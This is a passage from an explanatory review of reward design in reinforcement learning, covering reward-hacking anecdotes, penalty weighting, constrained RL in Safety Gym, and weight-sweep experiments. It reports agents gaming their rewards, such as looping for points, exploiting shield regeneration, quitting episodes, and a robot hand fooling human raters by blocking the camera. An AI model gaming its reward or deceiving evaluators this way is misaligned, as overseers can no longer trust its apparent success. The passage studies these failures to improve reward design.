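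A third version, in course slides from Brown University (2024), attributes the circling to a different cause: a bonus for balancing that could add up to more than the reward for reaching the goal. The slides suggest adjusting the relative sizes of the two. That would be a fault in the weights, but the actual reward counted progress and did not penalize retreat, which a designer could correct without changing any weight.

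Ng and colleagues reported a similar failure in the paper that introduced potential-based shaping. David Andre and Astro Teller were training a robot to play soccer and, because possession matters in the game, rewarded it for touching the ball. The robot learned to stay next to the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as possible. The number of touches is a poor measure of possession because tapping the ball repeatedly counts for more than holding it in one long contact.

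Ng and colleagues trace such failures to shaping rewards that are not potential-based. If the robot gained 1 for making contact with the ball and lost 1 for breaking it, repeated tapping would earn nothing overall. The evidence for the soccer case is thin, however. Andre and Teller told Stuart Russell, one of Ng's co-authors, about it privately, and the published account gives neither the size of the reward nor any fix.

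### The upside-down brick

Popov and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to stack one Lego brick on another. To encourage lifting, the reward included a term for the height of the brick's underside. The arm turned the brick over instead of lifting it.

If both bricks are 3 centimetres tall, stacking the first brick on the other raises its bottom face from 0 to 3 centimetres above the table. Flipping it upside down on the table does the same. Both outcomes earn the same reward for height, but tipping a brick over is much easier than grasping it, lifting it and setting it down on a small target.

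Changing the weight on this term would therefore not help. The designer has to measure something else, such as the height of the brick's centre, which is 1.5 centimetres for the overturned brick and 4.5 centimetres for the stacked one.

### Rewards taken from video games

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes an agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The reward was the game's own score, so the researchers did not choose the weights. Most players try to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect how well a player raced, so it included the game in an internal benchmark.

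The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. Although it was not racing, it scored 20% more points on average than human players. According to Clark and Amodei, no boat could have scored as much by completing the course normally.

Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) retell the CoastRunners case in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 anecdotes about machine learning. They call CoastRunners an Atari game, but OpenAI ran it as a web game through Universe, its software for training agents. They also point out that the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been arranged differently or if there had been no lagoon. The same reward formula may therefore work on one course and fail on another.

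Clark and Amodei report no fix, but they suggest that agents could imitate human players, learn from human feedback, or infer from many similar games what a player is supposed to do. Human feedback can also be exploited, as OpenAI found a year later in a project that Dharna and colleagues include. People watched pairs of short video clips of a robot hand and chose the clip in which the hand came closer to grasping an object. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers then added visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

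The same collection describes a failure in NetHack, a dungeon game where the player must fetch an amulet from the lowest level and bring it back. Because agents almost never succeed, researchers usually train them on the game's score, which awards points for killing monsters, collecting gold and descending. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters.

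### StarCraft shields

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge is a benchmark in which two small armies fight and a separate agent controls each unit on one side. Unlike the reward in CoastRunners, its reward came from the researchers. Mikayel Samvelyan and his colleagues rewarded agents for reducing enemy units' hit points or shield points. But units of the Protoss faction regain their shields over time. Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that the agents passed up chances to destroy these units, let their shields recover and then damaged them again.

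He gives no reward values, but made-up ones show the incentive. Suppose an enemy has 50 shield points and 100 hit points, and each point of damage earns 1. Killing it at once earns 150, while stripping its shield ten times before killing it earns 600.

A large bonus for kills might not solve the problem, because the agents could still collect rewards for damaging the shields repeatedly before making the kill. The bonus would help only if waiting put the kill at risk, for instance because the battle was about to end, or if discounting reduced the bonus by more than the agents gained from waiting. Subtracting 1 for every shield point that the enemy regained would be more reliable, since each extra cycle would then earn nothing. Dharna and colleagues report that the designers patched the exploit but don't describe the patch.

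Removing the shaping terms exposed a different weakness, this time in the simulator. Jakob Foerster, who also worked on the benchmark, recalls that rewards kept rising in the first experiments without shaping. When the researchers watched the agents, they saw them running out of the area where the simulator let them control their units. StarCraft's built-in computer player then took over and fought the battle competently. Samvelyan and his colleagues changed the boundary rules to stop this, which was a more direct fix than any change to the reward weights would have been.

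### Jetbots and an accidental radio

In NVIDIA's *Exploring the RL problem*, a tutorial for the robot simulator Isaac Lab, simulated small wheeled robots called Jetbots have to drive in a commanded direction. The reward multiplies the robot's forward speed by a measure of how closely its heading matches the command, instead of adding them. If the command points behind the robot, both terms are negative when it drives in reverse, so their product is positive. The Jetbots learned to back up instead of turning round.

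If each term runs from −1 to 1, reversing towards a command directly behind the robot earns (−1) × (−1) = 1, as much as turning round and driving forward. Adding the terms instead would give −2 for reversing, but it would also give 1 to a robot that faced the right way without moving, or that drove at full speed at right angles to the command. The product gives 0 in both of those cases. NVIDIA notes that driving in reverse may be acceptable for this task, so whether the Jetbots failed depends on what the designer wanted.

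The problem also occurs in physical hardware. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell configured a physical circuit using an evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies and selects designs. They wanted an oscillator that produced a steady signal at 25,000 cycles per second. Their scoring function rewarded closeness to the target frequency, steadiness, and any output at all, even noise. The last reward was meant to give the search a starting point, much like a shaping term.

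The search produced a circuit that scored almost perfectly but did not oscillate stably. It used parts of the circuit board as an antenna and picked up radio waves from computers in the laboratory. The scoring function sampled the signal for only two milliseconds, or 50 cycles at the target frequency. The output looked steady over that period, but an oscilloscope showed its frequency fluctuating rapidly.

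### How far were the weights to blame?

People often cite these cases as warnings about badly chosen rewards in general. For hand-weighted rewards, it matters who chose the reward and whether a different weight could have prevented the behaviour.

| Case | What earned reward | Who chose it | Would a different weight help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | Getting closer to the goal | Experimenters | Yes, if arriving earned enough more than circling |
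| Soccer robot | Touching the ball | Experimenters | Yes, if playing well earned enough more than touching |
| Lego brick | Height of the underside | Experimenters | Not on this term |
| CoastRunners | Hitting targets | The game's makers | Not without a new term for progress |
| StarCraft | Damage to enemies | Benchmark designers | Only if delaying a kill was costly |

Even for the bicycle and the soccer robot, changing what the term measures is safer than changing its weight, because the right weight depends on how much reward the agent can collect by repeating the loop. The famous anecdotes are therefore mainly evidence that designers measure the wrong thing. They provide less evidence about what happens when every term measures something the designer wants and only the relative weights are wrong.

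### What anecdotes can show

One reliable report is enough to prove that a failure is possible, and it can also reveal the mechanism, especially if changing one thing stopped the behaviour. Dharna and colleagues include such a case from Peter Whidden, who trained an agent to play Pokémon Red. To encourage exploration, he rewarded the agent whenever the screen differed enough from every screen it had stored. The agent left the first room but stayed in one part of the starting town, where animated water, flowers and walking characters kept producing new images. Whidden suspected that the animations were earning the reward, so he raised the threshold for counting a screen as new. The agent then explored the rest of the map.

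This is good evidence for his explanation, because the threshold affected exactly the rewards he thought were responsible. Nobody reports a similar test for CoastRunners, such as removing the lagoon or changing the targets, so the claim that the agent would otherwise have raced remains a plausible guess.

*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* traces a popular story about a neural network that was supposed to detect tanks in photographs but learned to detect the time of day. The story illustrates a real danger in machine learning, but it probably never happened. Dharna and colleagues try to avoid this problem by going back to the people involved. Of their 26 anecdotes, 16 are previously undocumented and come from scientists' first-hand accounts, while the other ten come from the researchers' public descriptions. First-hand accounts can still leave out a lot. Samvelyan's, for example, explains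 the shield exploit clearly but doesn't give enough detail to calculate how much the agents gained or to repeat the experiment.

Even an accurate collection of failures can't show how often reward functions fail, because it doesn't record how many people tried. Twenty-six failures would be a rate of 26% among 100 reward functions and 0.026% among 100,000. Krakovna's list and the newer collection both grow when people send in surprising behaviour, so they leave out robots that learned to walk as intended. Dharna and colleagues conclude that unexpected behaviour is commonplace in modern AI. The experience of the more than 100 researchers whose work they cover makes this believable, but the cases can't confirm it because they chose the cases for being surprising.

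Published research doesn't supply the missing total either. Roy (2024) points out in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that most studies use established benchmarks with existing rewards. A count of successful papers would therefore include the same few rewards many times and leave out most of the drafts engineers discarded while building a new application.

The true rate could be lower than the collections suggest, but it could also be higher. Researchers may correct a bad reward in an afternoon and never mention it, and they can report only the failures they notice. A burning boat going in circles is obvious on video, but a robot that takes slightly shorter steps because a bonus is slightly too large may appear to have learned its task.

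## Case reports: agents that accepted a penalty, or stopped working to avoid one

Nineteen of the 23 terms in Bohlinger and Peters' reward for legged robots are penalties. In a weighted sum, an agent can incur a penalty repeatedly and still increase its total reward, as long as other terms add more than the penalty subtracts.

Suppose a delivery robot can save time by crossing a wet patch of floor, and the time saved adds 0.5 to its progress reward. The crossing takes ten steps. If the penalty for each step on the wet floor is 0.02, the robot gains a net 0.3 by crossing. At 0.1 per step, the penalties total 1, so going around is better. At 5 per step, the robot loses as much reward from one stray step as it would gain from ten shortcuts, and a robot that is still learning to steer may do best by staying where it is.

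Ray, Achiam and Amodei point out in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that designers cannot convert a safety requirement into the correct penalty weight and check it before training. The agent learns unsafe behaviour if the penalty is too small, and may learn nothing if it is too severe.

### Safety at a price of zero

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) is a suite of simulated tasks for measuring whether agents meet safety requirements while they learn. A robot has to reach a goal, press a button or push a box among hazard zones, fragile vases, pillars and moving obstacles. The robot is a simple vehicle called Point, a car with two driven wheels, or a four-legged machine called Doggo. The reward covers only the task, and the environment reports a separate cost of 1 for every step with an unsafe interaction. Episodes last 1,000 steps, and Ray and colleagues limited the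 average total cost to 25 per episode.

Two standard algorithms, PPO and TRPO, optimized the task reward alone, so unsafe steps carried no penalty. Three other algorithms had to stay within the limit. PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian subtract a weighted penalty for unsafe steps from the reward, raising the weight while the agent exceeds the limit and lowering it while the agent stays below. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) calculates a new weight at every update. The table shows averages over 18 environments, with PPO's results set to 1.

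| Algorithm | Return | Cost above the limit | Cost per step over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |

PPO-Lagrangian removed about 97% of PPO's excess cost, but its return was 76% lower. Ray and colleagues conclude that unconstrained agents score highly by taking unsafe actions. That is probably right, but the lost return overstates how much return an agent must lose to be safe, because some of the loss reflects poor learning. With Doggo, PPO-Lagrangian's return was 0.00 and TRPO-Lagrangian's was 0.05, although Doggo learned to walk well without constraints.

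PPO-Lagrangian achieved 35% of PPO's return in the nine environments with fewer dangers and 13% in the nine crowded ones. This suggests that a penalty weight tuned in one setting may not suit another, although the experiment didn't test any fixed weight above zero.

Ray and colleagues would rather have designers set a limit on a hazard than a penalty for it. They argue that safety usually has a saturation point, beyond which reducing the hazard further makes no useful difference, whereas a fixed penalty still applies to whatever hazard remains. Roy also proposes constraints as a more direct way to specify behaviour. Critics object that someone still has to define the cost functions, so mistakes may move from the reward to the constraint. Ray and colleagues reply that cost functions, like rewards, can be learned from people's judgements, and that a rule against hitting people applies to any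 task.

A Lagrangian method still maximises a weighted sum at each moment, so in the example of the robot that can stand, walk or sprint, walking would never be the best choice. With a limit of 4 on average energy, the penalty weight on energy would rise whenever the robot sprinted and fall whenever it stood, hovering around 5/3.

### Too reckless or too timid

*Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes Gran Turismo Sophy, a Sony AI agent that races in a realistic PlayStation driving game. Its reward was a hand-tuned weighted sum. The agent earned reward for progress along the track and for gaining on opponents, and lost reward for leaving the track, touching walls, slipping tyres and several kinds of collision.

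The collision penalties were hard to set because racing etiquette is vague. After a collision, human judges called stewards consider the context and decide whether a driver deserves a penalty. The agent received only a signal from the game that two cars had touched. The designers tried to base the penalties on blame, but as they modelled blame more accurately, they got agents that stewards and test drivers judged much too aggressive. This may be because an agent received no penalty for contact attributed to the other driver.

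For the final races, the designers penalized every collision regardless of fault and added penalties for contact that stewards would probably consider unacceptable. When they removed parts of these penalties in a test, the agent became notably more aggressive.

On the Circuit de la Sarthe, where the cars can exceed 300 kilometres per hour, a larger penalty for any collision made the agent "very timid". The designers therefore added a narrower penalty. On straights, it applied when the agent ran into the back or side of another car. In curves, it applied to any collision unless an opponent had hit the agent from behind. The narrower penalty mainly discourages contact that the agent could have avoided, whereas a general one discourages all close racing. Wurman and colleagues mention the timid agent in one sentence and give no measurements, so their evidence for timidity is weaker than their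 evidence for recklessness.

The designers also saw a milder form of avoidance. Rewarded only for progress, an agent behind a fast opponent learned to follow it instead of risking a crash. If overtaking would raise the agent's future progress by 1%, and a crash would eliminate that progress, a crash risk of about 1% cancels the gain. The designers added a reward for gaining ground on nearby opponents and an equal penalty for falling back. Repeatedly passing and falling behind the same car therefore earned no net reward, for the same reason that a loop earns none under potential-based shaping.

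A penalty can also help an agent perform its task. In solo time trials, removing the penalty for leaving the track cut the share of laps within bounds from 98% to 90% and slowed the average lap from 114.47 to 115.07 seconds. The agent earned no progress reward while off the track, so the penalty probably helped it learn the fast route.

Even after this tuning, the designers picked the agent that raced without relying on the reward. They saved thousands of policies, filtered them by lap time, collisions and other measures, and had a committee and test drivers choose among those left. For the Sarthe race, they used one policy for the crowded start and a slightly more competitive one after 2,100 metres. In October 2021, the team of four Sophy cars beat four of the world's best players 104 points to 52, but received two penalties for excessive contact at Sarthe.

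### When quitting pays

A timid driver still finishes the race. If an episode can end early, an agent may have a cheaper way to avoid penalties.

Suppose that a walking robot loses 0.2 per step on balance, because its penalties exceed its progress reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, carrying on indefinitely is worth

−0.2 / (1 − 0.99) = −20

If a fall carries a penalty of 10 and ends the episode, falling at once is worth −10 and never falling is worth −20, so the robot should fall. If it falls after k steps, it gets −20 + 10 × 0.99ᵏ, which is highest when k is 0. A time limit changes little, because falling at once is still better whenever at least 69 steps remain, which is less than a second and a half at 50 steps per second.

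The discount factor matters as much as the penalty. With a discount factor of 0.999, the same loss of 0.2 per step adds up to −200, so even a fall penalty of 100 is too small to deter the robot from falling. Raising the discount factor can therefore backfire, as it did with the bonus that an agent could collect in a loop.

At a discount factor of 0.99, a single fall penalty of 10 is equivalent to a penalty of 0.1 at every step from then on. Walking loses 0.2 per step, so the robot does better by falling and lying on the ground. An alive bonus of 0.15 would reduce the loss from walking to 0.05 per step and make walking the better option.

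Irpan (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, recounts a coworker's attempt to teach an agent to navigate a room. The episode ended if the agent walked out of bounds, with no penalty for doing so. Negative rewards were plentiful and positive ones hard to get, so the agent learned to leave immediately and finish with 0. This is the same mechanism with a fall penalty of zero. Irpan says that the story is second-hand and that he hasn't seen a video of it. He gives no reward values, so readers can't check the arithmetic.

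Better evidence comes from imitation learning, in which an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) studied methods that train a second network, the discriminator, to estimate the probability D that an action came from the expert. The agent's reward rises with D. These rewards are learned, not hand-weighted, but the problem depends only on their sign.

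One common reward formula is log D, where D is the discriminator's estimated probability that the behaviour came from the expert. It is always negative, so it penalises the agent at every step and gives it a reason to end the episode if it can. Another formula can give positive or negative rewards, but most are negative early in training, when the discriminator can easily distinguish the agent's behaviour from the expert's. Kostrikov and colleagues report that agents trained with this formula commonly end episodes early instead of learning to imitate.

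A third formula, −log(1 − D), is always positive and has the opposite effect: an agent can earn more by taking longer to finish. In a worked example, the expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, earning about 0.3 and 0.477 for the two moves. With a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's route is worth 0.77. An agent that goes from state 2 back to state 1 before finishing gets nothing for the backward move but collects the 0.3 twice, for a discounted total of 1.06.

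Kostrikov and colleagues then fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5, so every step earned the same positive reward whatever the agent did, and trained an agent to control Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Without any demonstrations, it scored around 1,000 on the task's own reward, about a third of the expert's score. A constant reward for each step the agent stays in the episode is an alive bonus, so the experiment shows how much behaviour such a bonus can produce by itself.

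The always-positive reward failed completely, even with 600 demonstrations, on tasks where a robot arm had to reach or push a block quickly. The fix was to learn a reward for the state after the episode ends, which these methods normally treat as worth 0. The discriminator could then learn that the expert was trying to finish. For a hand-weighted reward, the equivalent is to set explicit values for finishing, falling and leaving, which otherwise default to 0.

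### Bad weights or stuck learning?

An agent may quit even when another policy would earn more reward, because training failed to find that policy. This may have happened to Irpan's navigation agent, since reaching the target could have been worth more than leaving the room if the agent had learned to do it.

Suppose a robot earns 1 for every step it moves, loses 50 for each collision, and gets 0 for standing still. A beginner that collides on 3% of its steps averages −0.5 per step, so it would score higher by standing still. A skilled robot that collides on 1% of its steps averages +0.5, which is better than standing still. But a robot that has learned to stand still gets no practice and may never become skilled. This is one reason to phase in penalties during training, as Bohlinger and Peters do.

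Irpan describes two learning failures in which penalties played little part. HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that moves in a vertical plane, earns reward for its forward speed. In one run, it learned to push itself along on its back. Irpan guesses that it first found that falling forward earned more than standing, and then that a hard push produced a backflip and slightly more reward. From there, wriggling forward upside down was easier to learn than getting up and running. In the other case, a two-segment arm meant to reach for a target began with almost random, extreme motor commands and kept spinning. Small changes to the commands weren't enough to stop it.

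Writing in 2018, Irpan considers such dead ends much more common than reward hacking. This is a practitioner's impression and he gives no count, but it is a good reason not to assume that badly chosen weights cause every strange gait.

The most direct check is to take a policy that already does the job acceptably, such as a hand-written controller or an earlier trained policy, and calculate its return under the current reward, using the same discount factor and rules for ending an episode as in training. In the falling example, quitting has a return of −10. If a known good gait loses 0.15 per step, its return is −15, which is lower than the return for falling, so the designer has to change the weights or the terms. If the gait gains 0.05 per step, its return is +5. Walking then already scores higher than falling, and the designer should work on the training instead, for example by adding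 exploration, starting episodes from more helpful positions or starting from the good policy.

The distinction matters because the wrong remedy can do harm. More training won't help a robot that earns the most reward by falling, and may make it fall sooner. Cutting the collision penalty may get a stuck robot moving, but the penalty may then be too small to discourage collisions once the robot can drive.

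The check has limits. If a good policy earns a higher return than the bad behaviour, training did not reach the highest-scoring policy, but some third behaviour might score higher than both and be worse than either. If the good policy earns a lower return, the reward function ranks the bad behaviour above that particular policy, but a more polished version might still score higher than the bad behaviour, so it is worth testing the best policy available.

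If no good policy exists yet, the designer can train with the penalties switched off and then raise them slowly. If the robot still does the task at full penalties, and gets a higher total reward than the robot that gave up, then giving up was not the best choice under the original weights. Safety Gym completes only the first half of this test for its Doggo robot, which learned to walk without constraints and achieved almost nothing with them. Nobody produced a safe policy with a good return for comparison. Ray and colleagues blame the algorithms, which is plausible because the simpler Point robot was both safe and useful in several environments.

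## Controlled experiments: changing the weights and measuring the result

A robot with a badly weighted reward can look the same on video as a robot whose training got stuck. To help tell them apart, researchers can train many agents, changing one thing at a time and grading every agent on the same measure. Some train more capable agents on the same faulty reward, while others keep the agent fixed and vary the weights.

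### Nine faulty rewards

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt built nine proxy rewards for four simulated environments. The agents controlled cars in traffic, set a city's COVID restrictions, gave insulin to a patient with diabetes, or flew a plane in the Atari game Riverraid. Pan and colleagues trained each agent on a proxy and then scored it on the true reward.

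They distinguish misweighting from two other kinds of error. An ontological error measures a concept with the wrong quantity, such as average speed instead of commute time. A scope error applies a measure to too small an area.

| Environment | Error in the proxy | Kind | Did the true reward drop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty on acceleration too small | Misweighting | No |
| Traffic | Penalty on lane changes too small | Misweighting | Yes, abruptly |
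| Traffic | Speed replaces commute time | Wrong measure | Yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | Speed monitored only near the merge | Wrong scope | Yes, abruptly |
| COVID | Penalty on health cost too small | Misweighting | No |
| COVID | Political cost ignored | Wrong measure | Yes, abruptly |
| Riverraid | Weight on smooth movement too small | Misweighting | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting included | Wrong measure | No |
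| Diabetes | Health risk replaces treatment cost | Wrong measure | Yes, but not abruptly |

The main variable was the size of the agent's neural network, which varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the environment. Larger networks generally earned a higher proxy reward, but the true reward dropped with five of the nine proxies. Only one of those five was a misweighting, although four misweightings were tested. In four of the five cases, the true reward dropped suddenly at a certain network size, as the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour.

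In the paper's opening example, a car merging onto a highway, the proxy reward measures the wrong thing. The designer wants short commutes, but the proxy rewards average speed. With small networks, the car merges and slows the other traffic slightly. With larger networks, it stops on the ramp.

Suppose that 19 cars on the highway and one on the ramp all travel 3 kilometres. If the ramp car merges, everyone drives at 25 metres per second and takes 120 seconds. If it stops, the other 19 drive at 30 metres per second, and the average speed of all 20 rises to 28.5. But if the stopped car waits 20 minutes before driving at the same speed as the others, the average commute rises to 160 seconds. A larger weight on speed would only make stopping more attractive.

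A misweighting isn't always easy to distinguish from a wrong measure. This proxy ignores political cost, which is the same as giving it a weight of zero, so one could count the proxy as an extreme misweighting. The larger networks imposed COVID restrictions early, before hospitals showed much sign of an outbreak. This kept both infections and average restrictions low, but Pan and colleagues assume such early measures would be unpopular.

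They also checked whether the proxies were simply poor measures of the true reward. Only the proxy that replaced commute time with speed was negatively correlated with the true reward. Reward hacking occurred even where the correlation was clearly positive, so a designer can't rule out hacking by checking that the two rewards usually rise together.

### Is misweighting mostly harmless?

Only one case out of four was harmful, but another result from the same study makes it doubtful that wrong weights matter less than wrong measures. In Riverraid, the true reward is for surviving and flying smoothly, and the misweighted proxy penalizes jerky flying too little. Pan and colleagues list this proxy as harmless, but when they trained an agent on it for longer, the true reward rose at first and then fell while the proxy reward kept rising.

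The list probably summarizes the experiments on network size. If so, "harmless" means that larger networks did no damage at one length of training, and longer training could still do some damage.

A separate part of the study raises a similar doubt. To test methods for detecting reward hacking, one of the researchers labelled trained policies as acceptable or problematic by comparing their true rewards, leaving out ambiguous cases. Of the policies trained on misweighted traffic rewards, 7 of 10 were problematic on the merging road and 9 of 12 on a road with a bottleneck. The main list has only two misweighted traffic rewards, one of them supposedly harmless. If the labelled policies were trained on these same two rewards, the supposedly harmless one produced mostly problematic policies. However, the labels are relative, so a problematic policy may be only somewhat worse than the others.

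These results are from 2022 and come from small networks. The policies used as trusted examples had one or two layers of 4 to 96 units. With other training methods, the sudden drops may occur at other sizes or not at all. Pan and colleagues also don't report how many training runs they did for each network size. They tested only one wrong set of weights for each misweighting, so the study can't show how far a weight can be from the right value before it does harm. Measuring that requires a sweep, which means training agents on a range of weights.

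### Adding penalties one at a time

*Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2021) ran a sweep of reward weights for a simulated game character at the video game company Ubisoft. The character had to reach a goal while looking at a marker at least 90% of the time. In harder versions, it also had to stay out of lava and avoid running out of energy, each 99% of the time. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, plus a small shaping reward for getting closer, and lost a fixed amount for each step on which it broke a rule.

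They tried seven weights for each penalty, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, and trained one agent for each combination.

| Penalties in the reward | Agents trained | Agents that did the task well and kept the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Not looking at the marker | 7 | Those with weights from 0.1 to 2 |
| Not looking; lava | 49 | 2 |
| Not looking; lava; no energy | 343 | 0 |

A wide range of weights worked when the only penalty was for not looking at the marker, because looking at it barely interferes with walking to the goal. Lava, however, can lie on the route, and once a lava penalty was added, most agents either broke a rule or did badly at reaching the goal. Two agents succeeded. One had a penalty of 0.1 for not looking and 2 for lava, and the other had 0.25 for not looking and 1 for lava.

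More terms also mean more ways to get a weight wrong. If half the values for each penalty worked regardless of the other weights, about 12 of the 49 agents and 43 of the 343 would have succeeded. Far fewer did, which suggests that the right weight for one penalty depends on the others.

The range of weights searched may have contributed to the failures. Roy and colleagues list a discount factor of 0.9 for this environment, so even the smallest penalty in the search, 0.1 per step, adds up to 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1 over an unlimited run. That equals the reward for reaching the goal, which discounting reduces to about 0.35 when the goal is ten steps away. Both successes had small penalties for not looking, so a search that included penalties below 0.1 might have found more.

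Each combination had only one agent, so luck could also have decided individual results. Roy and colleagues later trained agents that reached the goal while obeying five rules, including these three. They set limits on how often the agent could break each rule and let the algorithm adjust the weights. The earlier failures therefore don't show that the three rules were impossible to satisfy together.

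But those agents trained for 10 million steps, compared with 3 million in the sweep. With adjustable weights alone, they obeyed all five rules but never learned to reach the goal. They succeeded only after Roy and colleagues added a requirement to reach it in 99% of episodes, so part of the difficulty was in learning.

### Bonuses, distance and effort

In *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction*, Selder, Kristensson and colleagues (2025) found that a simulated human arm was much more tolerant of wrong weights. The arm has 26 muscles and learns tasks such as pressing a button that matches a colour on a screen. Its reward combines a bonus for completing the task, a penalty for the distance between finger and target, and an optional penalty for effort. They trained 517 policies across all their experiments.

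Without the effort penalty, the arm reached a 100% success rate on the button task with every bonus from 0.5 to 100. With a bonus of 0 or 0.25, it moved to the button but often failed to press it. Very large bonuses slowed learning, which took 12 million steps at a bonus of 8 and 24 million at 100.

The distance weight made little difference either. Selder and colleagues describe their distance weights as spanning three orders of magnitude, but the values they list run from 0.1 to 10, a factor of 100. At the low end, the arm sometimes hit a button with the back of the hand and needed several attempts, but it still succeeded, so the success rate alone would not have shown the problem.

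This tolerance makes sense because an arm has to get close to a button before it can press it, so the two terms reward compatible behaviour. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) describes a similar threshold in a small grid world with a single penalty. Weights of 1, 5 and 10 all worked well, while a weight of 0.001 had about the same effect as no penalty.

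Effort is different because the arm can avoid it by not moving. Selder and colleagues kept the distance weight at 1 and the bonus at 8, and varied the effort weight from 0.05 to 20. Success began to fall at weights of about 2, depending on how they measured effort. At weights above 10, agents trained with three of the four effort measures couldn't complete the task or pressed only the nearest button. In a second task, where the finger had to follow a moving target, the arm didn't move at all when one of the effort measures had too large a weight.

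The fourth measure, the sum of squared muscle signals, worked over the widest range of weights. But the four formulas produce numbers of different sizes, so the same weight can mean a large penalty in one and a small penalty in another, and the wider range doesn't necessarily make the fourth measure better.

The effect of the bonus also depended on how often the agent could collect it. In the tracking task, the agent received it at every step the finger was inside the target, and a bonus of 8 made tracking worse than bonuses between 0.125 and 1. At 20 steps per second, a bonus of 8 could total 1,600 over a ten-second episode, whereas the agent receives it only once for a button press. Selder and colleagues suspect this accumulation explains why smaller bonuses worked better.

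### Rewarding a posture or an improvement

Whether a reward is given once or repeatedly also matters for shaping terms. Jeon and colleagues tested this on their simulated running humanoid. They first tuned a basic reward for following speed commands and fixed its weights. They then added one of three shaping terms, which rewarded an upright body, a height of 0.6 metres, or straight and symmetrical legs. They tested each term in a plain form, given at every step, and a potential-based form, given only for improvement.

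Researchers varied the weight of each term from a tenth to ten times its tuned value and graded the robots on the basic reward alone. The results changed little with potential-based terms, but larger weights on plain terms made the robots adopt the rewarded posture at the expense of running well. The upright term hurt performance most because a running body naturally sways and leans into turns.

The comparison favours the potential-based terms, partly because the two forms started from different weights. The tuned weight on staying upright was 5 in the plain form and 1 in the potential-based form, so the largest weights were 50 and 10. With the largest weight in the plain form, a robot receives up to 50 per step for staying upright, more than three times the 15 it receives for perfect tracking of speed and turning. With the largest weight in the potential-based form, it receives at most 10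 for straightening up and loses that reward if it leans over again.

Even at equal weights, the plain form would have far more influence. Jeon and colleagues' potential-based form omits the discount factor, which leaves a bonus in the reward. At a weight of 10, that bonus is at most 0.1 per step, compared with 10 per step in the plain form.

With tuned weights, all three kinds of reward performed similarly over ten training runs each. The robots trained without shaping scored slightly higher on the basic reward than those trained with plain shaping, but they ran with their legs turned inwards and often fell in fast turns. Plain shaping fixed the gait, but a designer who looked only at the basic reward would have rejected it.

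Potential-based shaping did less well in Lee, Hong and Agrawal's *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (2024). The paper compared several ways of combining a simple task reward with a benchmark's hand-written reward, using 29 simulated robot tasks and five training runs per method. Robots trained with the hand-written reward in potential-based form did no better than those trained with the task reward alone.

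The theoretical guarantee doesn't cover what a limited training run will produce, although Lee and colleagues conclude that it rarely holds in practice. The studies' results may differ because the robots already had different amounts of guidance. Jeon and colleagues' basic reward gives credit for good tracking at every step, whereas many of Lee and colleagues' tasks give 1 for success and 0 otherwise. A potential-based term is easier to weight safely, but it may not provide enough guidance for a robot that otherwise receives almost none.

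### The cost of a fixed energy penalty

In *Maximizing Quadruped Velocity by Minimizing Energy*, Mahankali, Lee and colleagues (2024) measured how an energy penalty affects speed. They trained a simulated four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1, to run straight ahead as fast as possible. They tested nine weights on the energy penalty, with three training runs for each, and kept the rest of the reward the same. They also tested EIPO, a method that adjusts the balance between speed and energy during training and gives priority to speed.

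| Weight on energy | Peak speed (metres per second) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.12 |
| 0.0001 | 1.55 |
| 0.001 | 1.64 |
| 0.01 | 1.45 |
| 0.02 | 1.37 |
| Adjusted during training (EIPO) | 2.86 |

The smallest penalty reduced the peak speed by 27%, and a penalty 200 times larger reduced it by only another 12%. A simple trade-off between speed and energy is unlikely to produce this pattern. The task reward is roughly the forward speed, so slowing from 2.12 to 1.55 metres per second loses about 0.57 in reward per step. At a weight of 0.0001, the slower gait would have to use about 5,700 watts less to make up for that loss. For comparison, in another task, Mahankali and colleagues ended any episode in which the robot used more than 800 watts. Unless the faster gait was extremely wasteful in simulation, the penalty probably changed what the robot learned more than it changed which gait was best.

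The robot trained on the task reward alone was slower than the robot trained with EIPO. This also points to a learning problem. Training failed to find the fastest gait, and a poorly chosen energy weight cannot be the cause because there was no energy penalty.

The sweep changed the alive bonus as well as the energy penalty. The energy formula includes an alive bonus of 200, multiplied by the same weight as the penalty, because the penalty alone could encourage a robot to end the episode early. At the largest weight, the bonus is 4 per step, more than the reward for running at 2.86 metres per second. A robot therefore loses more reward by falling, which may favour slower, safer running.

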